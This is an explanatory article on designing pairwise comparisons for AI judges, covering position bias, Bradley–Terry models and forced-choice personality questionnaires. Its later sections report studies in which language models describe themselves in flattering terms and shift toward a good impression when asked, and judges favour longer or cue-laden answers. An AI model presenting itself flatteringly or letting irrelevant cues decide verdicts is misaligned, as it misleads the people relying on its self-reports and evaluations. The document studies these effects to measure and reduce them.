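# Designing comparison pairs for AI judges: effects on reliability and bias

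## What a pairwise judgement is and how its reliability is measured

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that evaluates texts or other options in place of a human rater. In a pairwise judgement, the judge reads a pair of options and gives a verdict on which is better.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case. A user asked two chatbots what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeated phrases about the money supply, while the other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, received both conversations under the labels Assistant A and Assistant B. It criticised A's answer as repetitive and chose B.

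Developers collect thousands of verdicts like this to rank models. *FairJudge* (2026), which describes a model trained to judge, also lists preference learning and supervision as uses. In those uses, the winning option becomes training data for another model, so the judge's errors can affect how that model behaves. Researchers also ask models to choose between pairs of statements or outcomes to survey the models' own values. These surveys have no answer key, and the verdicts are themselves the results.

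Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a list, and that pairs can separate objects a respondent would otherwise just label as liked or disliked together. For AI judges, Zheng and colleagues expect scores for single answers to miss subtle differences, and to shift more than pairwise results do when the judge model changes. However, pairs give information only about differences, so two respondents can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, since n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten options and 4,950 for a hundred.

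### Reliability, bias and validity

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when asked the same question again. Bias is a systematic effect on the verdict from something that should not matter, such as an answer's length or its position in the prompt. Validity is whether the chosen option is in fact better on the quality the evaluation is meant to measure.

A judge that always picks the first option is perfectly repeatable but useless, and some real judges have a milder form of this problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, 16 of them for both repeatability and bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias, 0.192 on a scale where 0 means that the two positions win equally often and 0.5 means that one position always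 wins. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Someone who measured only repeatability, by rerunning the prompts, would have chosen Qwen 3 8B as the best judge.

Some papers use these words differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" to include validity and resistance to bias as well. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) stays closer to psychometrics, the science of measuring minds with tests. It first checks whether a judge measures consistently, and compares the judge with people only if it passes. Its reliability coefficient is the share of variation in the judge's measurements that reflects real differences in quality rather than measurement error. The conventional minimum is 0.7.

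Measuring validity requires an outside standard, usually human verdicts or questions with known answers. The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which judge and human agree, but two raters will agree on some pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. On the MT-Bench questions, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they set at about one third, but correcting for that rate would lower 0.849 only to 0.77. The raw figure also excludes pairs that human raters called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining drop. The figure of 85% agreement therefore overstates how closely the judge matches human raters across the whole set.

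A high kappa is evidence of a judge's reliability only for the use in which it was measured. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that a judge's errors can preserve, inflate or reverse the difference a study is meant to measure. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time can still rank the worse of two systems first if nearly all its errors favour that system.

### Judging the same pair in both orders

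Position bias can be detected without knowing the right answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that swapping two summaries cannot change which one is better. If the verdict changes with the swap, the judge was wrong at least once.

The judge compares two options, i and j, in two separate runs, once with i first and once with j first. This is the usual form of counterbalancing, which means showing options equally often in each position. Suppose the judge cannot declare a tie. Psychologists call this format forced choice and have long used it in questionnaires. The two runs together then have four possible outcomes.

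| Outcome | Position chosen when i is first | Position chosen when j is first | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option i twice | first | second | stable preference for i |
| Option j twice | second | first | stable preference for j |
| First position twice | first | first | reversal towards the first position (primacy) |
| Second position twice | second | second | reversal towards the second position (recency) |

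The table is easy to misread because a judge that sticks to the same option must change its answer letter when the options swap places. A judge that returns "A" both times has therefore switched options, which is called a same-slot reversal.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same option in both orders, so it counts the first two outcomes. The other two outcomes show the direction of position bias, measured as the number of "second position twice" pairs minus the number of "first position twice" pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. This score runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first position, to +1, when it always picks the second. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call it preference fairness in *Judging the Judges*. Their formula weights each count by its share of the reversals and then rescales, but for pairs the weighting cancels and leaves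 the plain difference.

To measure repetition stability, Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times, took the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and averaged this share over all prompts. With three runs and two options, a judge that picks at random would score 0.75 on average, so the practical floor is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

Here are invented results for four judges, each with 100 pairs:

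| Judge | i twice | j twice | First position twice | Second position twice | Position consistency | Direction | Repetition stability (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 42 | 28 | 24 | 6 | 70% | −0.18 | 0.98 |
| Q | 42 | 28 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Always first | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | −1 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |

P and Q have the same position consistency for different reasons. If position has no effect on a judge, swapping the order is just another rerun, and the judge should reverse about as often as it disagrees with itself on identical prompts. Q's stability of 0.85 over three runs means that two runs disagree 30% of the time, and Q reverses on 30% of its pairs, so it is a noisy judge without position bias. P's stability of 0.98 means that two runs disagree only 4% of the time, so noise alone cannot produce its 30 reversals.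 A coin toss would give a position consistency of about 50%, so noise alone cannot explain a value clearly below that.

Norman and colleagues report the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half, which would be 0.09 for P and 0 for Q. A judge can therefore score near zero on this measure and still reverse often, if it reverses equally in both directions.

Zarei and colleagues made the comparison between reruns and swaps with real judges. Four models judged pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length. For 50 articles the researchers ran all six pairings of four summarising models in both orders, and repeated the whole set three times with identical prompts. These are the forced-choice results:

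| Judge | Verdicts that change between identical runs | Same-slot reversals (range over three passes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% |

Order accounts for almost every reversal by GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-OSS-120b, which samples its reasoning afresh on each run, more than half of the reversals could be noise. The summaries were closely matched, which helps to explain why all four judges reversed so often. Position consistency usually rises with the quality gap, which is how far apart the two options are on the quality the judge is assessing.

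Repetition stability also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. They used 0 in their own runs, whereas Shi and colleagues used 1. Even at 1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reached a stability of 0.90 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks on which judges could declare ties, but its position consistency was 0.23 and its direction +0.75. A model's direction can also vary between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench, which is practically neutral, and 0.22 on DevBench.

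MT-Bench brought position bias in AI judges to wide notice in 2023, long after researchers had seen order effects in human judges. Zheng and colleagues built a deliberately hard test from the benchmark's 80 two-part questions by having GPT-3.5 answer each first question twice, which gave pairs of answers of very similar quality. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, partly because of the names given to the two assistants. When the researchers renamed them, its consistency rose to 56.2%.

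Those models are long obsolete. Many newer ones do better, but a designer cannot assume that a recent model is free of the problem. On the scale from 0 to 0.5, Norman and colleagues measured 0.004 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both released within a few months of the test, scored 0.083 and 0.094, worse than the 2024 model GPT-4o at 0.045.

### Noisy comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

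The counts above describe what a judge did, but separating the effect of quality from the effect of position requires a model of how verdicts arise. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed one to explain why the same observer, comparing the same two weights or handwriting samples, gives different answers on different occasions. In this model, each look at a specimen produces an impression, and impressions of the same specimen fluctuate around a typical value. The observer compares the two impressions and picks the stronger. These fluctuations rarely change the verdict when the specimens' typical values are far apart, but the weaker specimen often wins when they are close.

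In Thurstone's simplest case, all impressions vary independently and by the same amount, following a bell curve. A specimen that is better by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) then wins about 76% of comparisons. Thurstone allowed no "equal" answers. He treated independence as a simplifying assumption, because the two impressions in a comparison can be linked. An observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens. Contrast can instead push the two impressions apart, so that an unusually fine specimen makes the other look slightly worse.

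The Bradley–Terry model rests on the same idea with slightly more convenient mathematics. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each option has a strength, a single number, and only the difference between two strengths matters:

P(i beats j) = σ(Δ), with Δ = strength of i − strength of j

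P(i beats j) is the probability that the judge picks i over j. Δ (delta) is the quality gap, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e ≈ 2.718. This S-shaped curve turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Negative gaps mirror these, so −1 gives 27%.

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and Δ is the natural logarithm of those odds (the log-odds). Adding gaps therefore multiplies odds. If i beats j at 3 to 1 and j beats k at 2 to 1, then under the model i must beat k at 6 to 1. This strong assumption places all options on a single scale, and it fails when a judge values different things in different pairs.

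Cattelan shows that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models share a formula and differ only in the noise distribution, which is normal in Thurstone's model and logistic in Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues say the fitted results are usually very similar in practice. Both models estimate only relative strengths, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Both also fail on lopsided data. If one option wins every comparison, no finite strength is high enough to fit. Butler and Whelan (2000) treat this problem in detail in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

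Thurstone's basic case was a single person who judged the same pair many times. An AI judge at temperature 0 may give the same verdict on every run, which leaves hardly any fluctuation to model. Its verdicts can still vary from question to question, so when i and j are two chatbots that answer hundreds of questions, σ(Δ) is best read as the share of questions on which the judge prefers i's answer.

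### Adding position to the model

In taste tests people may prefer a sample because they tried it first, and in sport the home team has an advantage. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added such an effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. In the form that Butler and Whelan give, the strength of whichever option comes first is multiplied by a constant. On the log-odds scale, multiplying becomes adding:

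- with i first, the log-odds that i wins are Δ + δ
- with i second, the log-odds that i wins are Δ − δ

The lowercase delta, δ, is the advantage of the first position. The judge leans towards the first item if δ is positive and towards the second if it is negative. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to plain Bradley–Terry.

With a gap of Δ = 1 and a position effect of δ = 0.5, option i wins with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, when it comes first and σ(0.5), or 62%, when it comes second. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the four swap outcomes: the judge picks option i twice in 51% of cases, option j twice in 7%, the first position twice in 31% and the second position twice in 11%. So a judge with a real preference for i and a moderate position effect still picks a different option when the order is swapped in 42% of cases.

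The reversals give an estimate of δ that doesn't depend on the quality gap. Under this model, the ratio of "first position twice" to "second position twice" equals e^(2δ), because Δ cancels out. Judge P in the invented table had 24 of the former and 6 of the latter, a ratio of 4. So δ is half the natural logarithm of 4, or 0.69, which means that coming first doubles an option's odds of being chosen. The calculation works even when the pairs differ widely in quality gap, provided that δ is the same for all of them.

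That proviso is doubtful for AI judges. In the main experiment of Zarei and colleagues, with the summaries placed before the article, GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in both orders about 3.5 times as often as it chose the first position in both orders. By the formula, δ is −0.63. Yet GPT-4o-mini hardly ever changes its verdict on a rerun. A judge with almost no noise and a constant preference for the second position would never choose the first position in both orders, but GPT-4o-mini regularly does. Its position effect must therefore vary from pair to pair, and the single δ averages effects that differ in size and sometimes in direction.

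Analysts can still fit the model with standard tools. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a widely used statistics package, includes the position term under the name used in sports, home advantage. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same term to AI judges, lets it vary by judge, and adds terms for answer length and for a judge's affinity with particular models, including itself.

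## Matching options so that looking good does not decide the choice

Adding terms for position or answer length to a Bradley–Terry model corrects for an unwanted influence after the verdicts are collected. A designer can also reduce such an influence beforehand by choosing pairs whose options hardly differ on the feature that should not affect the verdict. Psychologists have worked on this since the 1940s with forced-choice questionnaires, where the unwanted influence is the respondent's wish to look good.

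Most personality questionnaires present one statement at a time, such as "Make friends easily", and ask respondents to rate how accurately it describes them on a Likert scale, or rating scale, for example from 1 to 7. A job applicant can give every flattering statement a 7 and every unflattering one a 1. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, or "faking good" when it is deliberate. A forced-choice questionnaire shows two or more statements together and asks which describes the respondent best, so the applicant cannot rank them all first. According to Brown's *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, the format also prevents respondents from agreeing with everything or keeping to the middle of the scale, and makes people who rate a colleague less able to let one admired quality lift all their ratings.

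Forced choice makes faking harder only if the statements look about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gives desirability ratings for 60 statements, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). The matched pair below is from the paper. The unmatched pair combines two statements from the same questionnaire.

| Pair | Statement | Trait | Desirability |
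|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Get chores done right away | conscientiousness | 8.07 |
| | Make friends easily | extraversion | 8.07 |
| Unmatched | Make friends easily | extraversion | 8.07 |
| | Find it difficult to get down to work | conscientiousness (low) | 1.95 |

An outgoing but disorganised applicant who answers the matched pair honestly picks "Make friends easily". Picking the statement about chores instead would not make a better general impression, so the applicant has little reason to lie. On the unmatched pair, a shy applicant who puts off work should honestly pick the second statement. But every applicant who wants the job will pick the first, so their answers don't show who is sociable or hard-working.

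### Building the pairs

Okada and colleagues built their questionnaire to give to language models, but the procedure is the one that psychologists use for people.

1. **Collect statements.** They started from a public pool of 100 statements about the "Big Five" personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low moods) and openness to experience. They dropped two statements about voting. Each statement has a keying. Agreeing with a positively keyed statement indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a negatively keyed one indicates less.
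2. **Rate desirability.** Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how desirable each statement is for an adult, 30 times each in shuffled order. A statement's score is the average of its 60 ratings.
3. **Allow only pairs from different traits.** Brown shows why with two statements that both describe someone who keeps paperwork in order. Conscientious people agree with both and careless people with neither, so both groups choose at random.
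4. **Minimise the desirability gap.** An optimisation program chose 30 pairs that made the largest gap within any pair as small as possible. Among the solutions that achieved this, it took the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps.
5. **Balance traits and keying.** The program had to use each trait 12 times and each of the ten combinations of two traits three times. It also had to include between 12 and 18 mixed-keyed pairs, which join a positively keyed statement to a negatively keyed one.

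The resulting pairs have an average gap of 0.03 points and a maximum of 0.18.

Using models as raters in step 2 is cheap and seems to work. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.99. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings. That check covers single words, not the statements themselves, and provides little evidence about groups of people whose norms differ from the average. For questionnaires aimed at people, *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using at least 30 human raters and preferring statements on which they agree. Agreement matters because an average near the middle of the scale can come from raters who all find a statement neutral or from raters who are divided between liking and disliking it.

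### How close the match must be

Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, asked 436 people which answer an ideal job applicant would give, and varied how closely the statements matched in desirability. If matching worked perfectly, people would not agree on an ideal answer. They agreed slightly even on the most closely matched sets, and noticeably more as the matching got worse.

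The researchers also varied the job, and the desirability of statements differed between jobs even within closely matched sets. In the matched pair above, "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" are equally attractive in general, but an applicant for a sales job would probably choose the second. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using desirability ratings for the specific job if the questionnaire will be used only for that job. They also point out that a statement can look better or worse beside another statement than it does alone, and they recommend having people rate desirability again once the statements are paired.

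In practice, questionnaire designers set a maximum gap. Escudero, Sorrel and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Forced-Choice Questionnaire Assembly*, describe 0.5 on a 5-point scale as common when the statements have the same keying. Li, Zhang and colleagues list earlier studies that used limits from 0.357 to 0.714. A gap of 0.5 is 12.5% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale, whereas the largest gap in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire is about 2% of the range of a 1-to-9 scale. They matched statements far more closely than usual, partly because they needed only 60 of 98 statements and used a program to search for the best combination.

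### Why simple scores cannot be compared between people

The obvious way to score a forced-choice questionnaire is to count how often a respondent picks statements about each trait. With 30 pairs, every respondent gets 30 points in total, and respondents differ only in how those points are divided among the traits. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself", because they measure each trait only relative to the same person's other traits.

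In Brown's example, two people each distribute 100 points among four statements according to how well each statement describes them. The last two columns add invented "true" levels of each trait on an absolute scale.

| Trait | Points from X | Points from Y | True level of X | True level of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 40 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Agreeableness | 10 | 60 | 1 | 36 |
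| Openness | 50 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 10 | 60 |

X gives openness 50 points and Y gives it only 10, but Y is the more open of the two if both distribute their points in proportion to their true trait levels. Y gives openness few points because most of them go to agreeableness. The scores are still useful for telling X that openness is X's most marked trait, but an employer cannot use them to choose between X and Y.

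The fixed total also distorts correlations. If one trait gains points, others must lose them, so ipsative scores correlate negatively on average even when the underlying traits correlate positively. For five traits with equally spread scores, the average correlation is always −0.25. The traits' correlations with any outside measure, such as job performance, must also offset one another, so some traits can appear to predict failure merely because others predict success.

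### How Thurstonian item response theory recovers levels

Item response theory is a family of models that estimate a person's traits from the answers to individual questions and allow for differences between those questions. In 2011 Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares combined it with Thurstone's idea that people choose the option that makes the stronger impression at that moment. In their model, the strength of that impression, which they call the statement's utility, depends on the respondent's trait:

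utility = statement's average + loading × trait + random error

The loading says how strongly the statement reflects its trait. It is positive for positively keyed statements and negative for negatively keyed ones. The respondent picks the statement with the higher utility, so only the difference between the two utilities can affect the answer. Okada and colleagues write this difference as

η = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) / √2

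where θ_R and θ_L are the respondent's levels on the traits behind the right and left statements, and a_R and a_L are the loadings. A positive η favours the right statement and a negative η the left. Dividing by √2 keeps the difference of two utilities on about the same scale as a single one. Their respondents also said how much better one statement fitted, in seven steps from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The model turns η into the probability of answering at step k or higher with the logistic function, as σ(η − κ), where κ is a threshold that the model estimates for each step of each pair.

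Comparing two people, V and W, shows how differences can reveal levels. V's conscientiousness is 1 and extraversion is −1, where 0 is average. W is one unit higher on both, at 2 and 0. Both people answer pairs in which the left statement is about conscientiousness and the right one is about extraversion.

| Loading of left statement | Loading of right statement | η for V | η for W |
|---|---|---|---|
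| 1 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.06 | −1.41 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

When both loadings are 1, V and W have the same η, and no number of such pairs can distinguish them. Unequal loadings separate them a little, and the mixed-keyed pair in the last row separates them clearly, because a negative loading turns the difference of the two traits into their sum. W, who is higher on both traits, strongly prefers the left statement, while V has no preference. The model can place people on a common scale by fitting their answers to many pairs at once.

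Brown and Bartram (2009), in *Improving Forced-Choice Measures with IRT*, rescored an existing commercial questionnaire with a model of this kind. Using far fewer statements than the full test, they obtained better scores than its ipsative scoring gave, comparable to scores from an unbiased questionnaire without forced choice. The document comes from the test's publisher, which had an interest in a shorter test. The method also depends on the pairs, because when loadings within them are nearly equal, as in the first row, the answers lack information that better statistics cannot recover.

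### Matching against mixed keying

Questionnaire designers disagree about whether to use mixed-keyed pairs. A mixed-keyed pair gives the most information about levels, but it usually puts a flattering statement beside an unflattering one. The unmatched pair at the start of this section was mixed-keyed. Xiao, Liu and Li (2017), in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, write that pairs of positively keyed statements recover the differences between traits but not their sums, while mixed-keyed pairs encourage respondents to fake.

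Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with real respondents. They arranged the same 60 statements, which cover six traits, into 20 groups of three in four different ways. Each participant received one version and picked the statements in each group that were most and least like them. The researchers analysed 2,147 participants who answered honestly. Three months later, people who returned gave 1,177 responses, answering as if applying for their dream job. Participants also completed an ordinary rating scale on both occasions.

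| Version | Average desirability gap (5-point scale) | Mixed-keyed groups out of 20 | Faking shift | Correlation with honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Rating scale | – | – | 0.47 | – |

The gap is the distance between the most and least desirable statements in a group. The faking shift is the average change in trait scores between the two occasions, in standard deviations. Both the shift and the correlation are corrected for measurement error.

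Version 4 was easier to fake than the rating scale, probably because the difference between a flattering and an unflattering statement is more obvious when they appear side by side. Forced choice without matching can therefore make faking easier. Version 1 resisted faking best but agreed least with the honest ratings. Its correlations with outside measures such as life satisfaction and behaviour at work also differed most from those of the rating scale.

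Faking shifted scores almost equally in versions 2 and 3, although the average gap was more than twice as large in version 3, so the average gap does not fully predict how easily people can fake. Faking raised honesty and emotionality scores more in version 2, and extraversion and openness scores more in version 3. As a compromise, Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend making at most 30% of the groups mixed-keyed and loosening the limit on the desirability gap to 1 to 1.5 points for those groups.

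Escudero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Graña and colleagues, who argue that mixed keying is unnecessary if the loadings within same-keyed pairs differ enough, as in the second row of the earlier table. Escudero and colleagues tested this by simulation. With 80 matched pairs and their best assembly method, reliability was 0.88 when a quarter of the pairs were mixed-keyed and 0.84 when none were. With 40 pairs, it was 0.80 and 0.76. However, they allowed mixed-keyed pairs a larger desirability gap, which may explain part of the advantage. The advantage disappeared when they repeated the comparison using the properties of 286 real statements. With 70 pairs, reliability was 0.78 with mixed keying and 0.79 without it, and with 35 pairs it was 0.71 and 0.70. None of the simulated respondents tried to look good, so these results don't show the drawbacks of mixed keying when respondents do.

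As a third solution, Xiao and colleagues propose adding a few ordinary rating questions to the forced-choice pairs. A rating gives direct information about the level of a trait, and in their simulations a few ratings were enough to improve the estimates, especially for short questionnaires with few traits. The added statements need to be ones that few respondents would endorse just to look good, because otherwise they bring back the problem that forced choice was meant to solve.

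### Matched pairs with language models as respondents

Researchers give language models personality questionnaires to describe how the models tend to answer and to check whether a model stays in a role. Training makes models helpful and inoffensive, and several studies have found that they also describe themselves in flattering terms. Okada and colleagues tested whether their 30 matched pairs reduce this effect.

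They created 50 personas with known levels on the five traits. The levels followed the correlations found in people, so agreeable personas, for example, also tended to be conscientious. Each description had one sentence per trait, with adjectives softened or strengthened by phrases such as "a bit" or "extremely". Nine models played every persona, three each from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.5 family and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family.

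Each persona answered the same 60 statements in two formats, once as single statements on a 7-point rating scale and once as 30 pairs with the seven-step comparison. It completed each format twice, once when asked to answer honestly and once when asked to make a really good impression. The researchers used item response theory to estimate trait levels in both formats. They calculated the shift for each trait as the average change from the honest to the good-impression answers, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the personas. They counted higher agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower neuroticism, as shifts in the flattering direction.

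Nine models and five traits give 45 results per format. All 45 shifted significantly in the flattering direction on the rating scale, but only 4 shifted significantly with matched pairs. The shifts shrank most for the models that had shifted most on the rating scale, although some models still shifted noticeably.

The count of 4 significant results out of 45 overstates the improvement. Because the researchers corrected for the large number of tests and used 50 personas, a shift had to reach about half a standard deviation to count as significant. They advise caution about shifts between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Some of the 41 other shifts may therefore be large enough to matter in practice.

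A small shift is useful only if the pairs still measure the traits. To check this, the researchers correlated the trait levels estimated from the honest answers with the levels they had assigned to the personas. With matched pairs, most correlations were 0.50 or higher, which the paper treats as acceptable; it calls 0.70 or higher "strong". The matched pairs therefore still recovered the personas' profiles, though often less accurately than the rating scale did.

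The comparison is not quite fair to the matched pairs. Each persona gave 60 answers on the rating scale but only 30 on the pairs, because each pair uses two statements. Fewer answers make estimates less precise in any format, so some of the loss may come from the shorter test rather than from forced choice. Okada and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the comparison with equal numbers of responses.

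The keying of the pairs is also a problem. The questionnaire contains 12 mixed-keyed pairs, the minimum that the procedure allowed, and all 12 involve neuroticism. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits on which a high level is undesirable, so a statement that indicates high neuroticism matches well in desirability with one that indicates low conscientiousness, as in "Get stressed out easily" and "Find it difficult to get down to work". If neuroticism is scored in reverse, as emotional stability, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs are keyed in the same direction.

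Suppose a model responds to the fake-good instruction by raising all five traits equally in the flattering direction. If the loadings within a pair are similar, both utilities rise or fall together by the same amount, so η and the answer do not change. Matching is supposed to give this protection, but it also means the questionnaire can hardly distinguish a persona that really is high on every desirable trait from one that is low on all of them. This explains part of the small shift, and probably part of the loss in recovery. Matched pairs are therefore better suited to describing the shape of a profile, such as more agreeable than conscientious, than to comparing how favourable two models' profiles are overall.

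An earlier study, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), had already compared forced choice with rating scales. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with groups of three statements from a 120-statement questionnaire. Statements in a group could differ by up to two points on a 10-point desirability scale, a much looser match than Okada and colleagues used. The models ranked each group with its statements shown in all six possible orders.

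The study reports higher consistency for forced choice in five of the six models. For GPT-4o the index was 0.923, against 0.733 on the rating scale, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.824 against 0.333. Only GLM-4-9B scored higher on the rating scale, with 0.853 against 0.784. However, the two indices measure different things, so comparing them cannot establish that one format is more reliable. The forced-choice index is the share of presentation orders in which a model gives its more common ranking of two statements, so it cannot fall below 0.5. The rating-scale index measures whether a model's answers to positively and negatively keyed statements agree, and it has no such floor.

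Li, Shi and colleagues also found much lower extraversion scores with forced choice and considered them closer to the models' real characteristics, but they had no known profiles to check this against. Their scoring added a point for a statement ranked first and subtracted one for a statement ranked last, with the signs reversed for negatively keyed statements. This makes the scores partly ipsative, so a model can score low on extraversion simply because it ranks statements about conscientiousness higher. They also concluded that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature, but they tested the effect of temperature only in the forced-choice format. Okada and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they knew the intended profiles and used a scoring model made for comparisons.

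### From questionnaires to comparisons of answers

When researchers use pairs to survey a model's own values or preferences, the model is a respondent, like a person filling in a questionnaire, so the methods above apply directly. Pairing a statement about honesty with one about cruelty would mainly show that the model recognises the acceptable answer. The model's own priorities can affect the choice more when the two values are equally respectable, such as honesty and kindness.

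A questionnaire uses statements to measure differences between respondents. When several AI judges compare two chatbots' answers, the evaluation instead uses the judges to measure the answers, so disagreement between judges is usually a sign of error.

Psychologists can safely match statements on desirability, an overall judgement of how good a statement looks, because they want to measure something else. The closest equivalent for answers is overall quality, which is what the judge is supposed to assess. If a designer paired answers that earlier raters had found equally good, the judge would have little left to assess, and the position of the answers could easily decide the verdict. Designers can still match answers on particular features that should not count, such as length. Which features those are depends on the task, just as Hughes and colleagues found that desirability depends on the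 job. Length is irrelevant in many tasks, but not when the user asked for a short answer.

Fixed totals are also less of a problem for answers. Each comparison without a tie produces one win, so the total number of wins is the same however good the options are. This does no harm when ranking options within one set, because a ranking needs only relative strengths, but it is a problem when comparing win rates from separate sets. A chatbot that wins 60% of its comparisons against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 40% against strong rivals, and only comparisons that link the two sets can show which is better.

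In the simulations by Escudero and colleagues, the effect of matching on reliability also depended on the correlation between a statement's loading and its desirability. With 40 pairs, each made of two statements with the same keying, and the best method of assembly, matching did not reduce reliability when that correlation was 0.20. At a correlation of 0.80, it lowered reliability from 0.75 to 0.71, because equally desirable statements also tended to have similar loadings and so made uninformative pairs. Matching answers on length can cause the same problem. If better answers in a collection also tend to be longer, pairs of equal length will tend to be close in quality.

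## Removing length and style differences between two answers

Two answers to the same question usually differ in more than quality. One may be longer, sound more confident or have more headings and bullet points. Any of these can be an irrelevant difference, meaning a difference that may decide the verdict even though it should not.

Irrelevant differences do the most harm when the answers are close in quality. Suppose answer i is better than answer j, but j is 100 words longer, and the judge's preference for length adds 1 to j's log-odds of winning. In the Bradley–Terry model, if i would win with log-odds Δ on quality alone, the length bias lowers this to Δ − 1. With a large quality gap of Δ = 3, i's chance of winning drops from 95% to 88%. With Δ = 0.5, it drops from 62% to 38%, so the judge is more likely to pick the worse answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues,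 2026) shows that collecting more verdicts does not correct this error, because the bias shifts every verdict in the same direction.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. They added irrelevant cues to pairs, such as a note claiming that most people prefer one answer. In most tests, a cue changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer overturned even confident verdicts.

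The quality gap may also explain conflicting results for GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with the same content, but one answer in each pair had extra clauses that sounded authoritative and added nothing. It chose the longer answer every time. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias of only 0.010 for the same model on MT-Bench, where answers come from different chatbots and often differ clearly in quality. That was the highest value among 21 judges, though they warn that they used one set of judging instructions and one measure of length.

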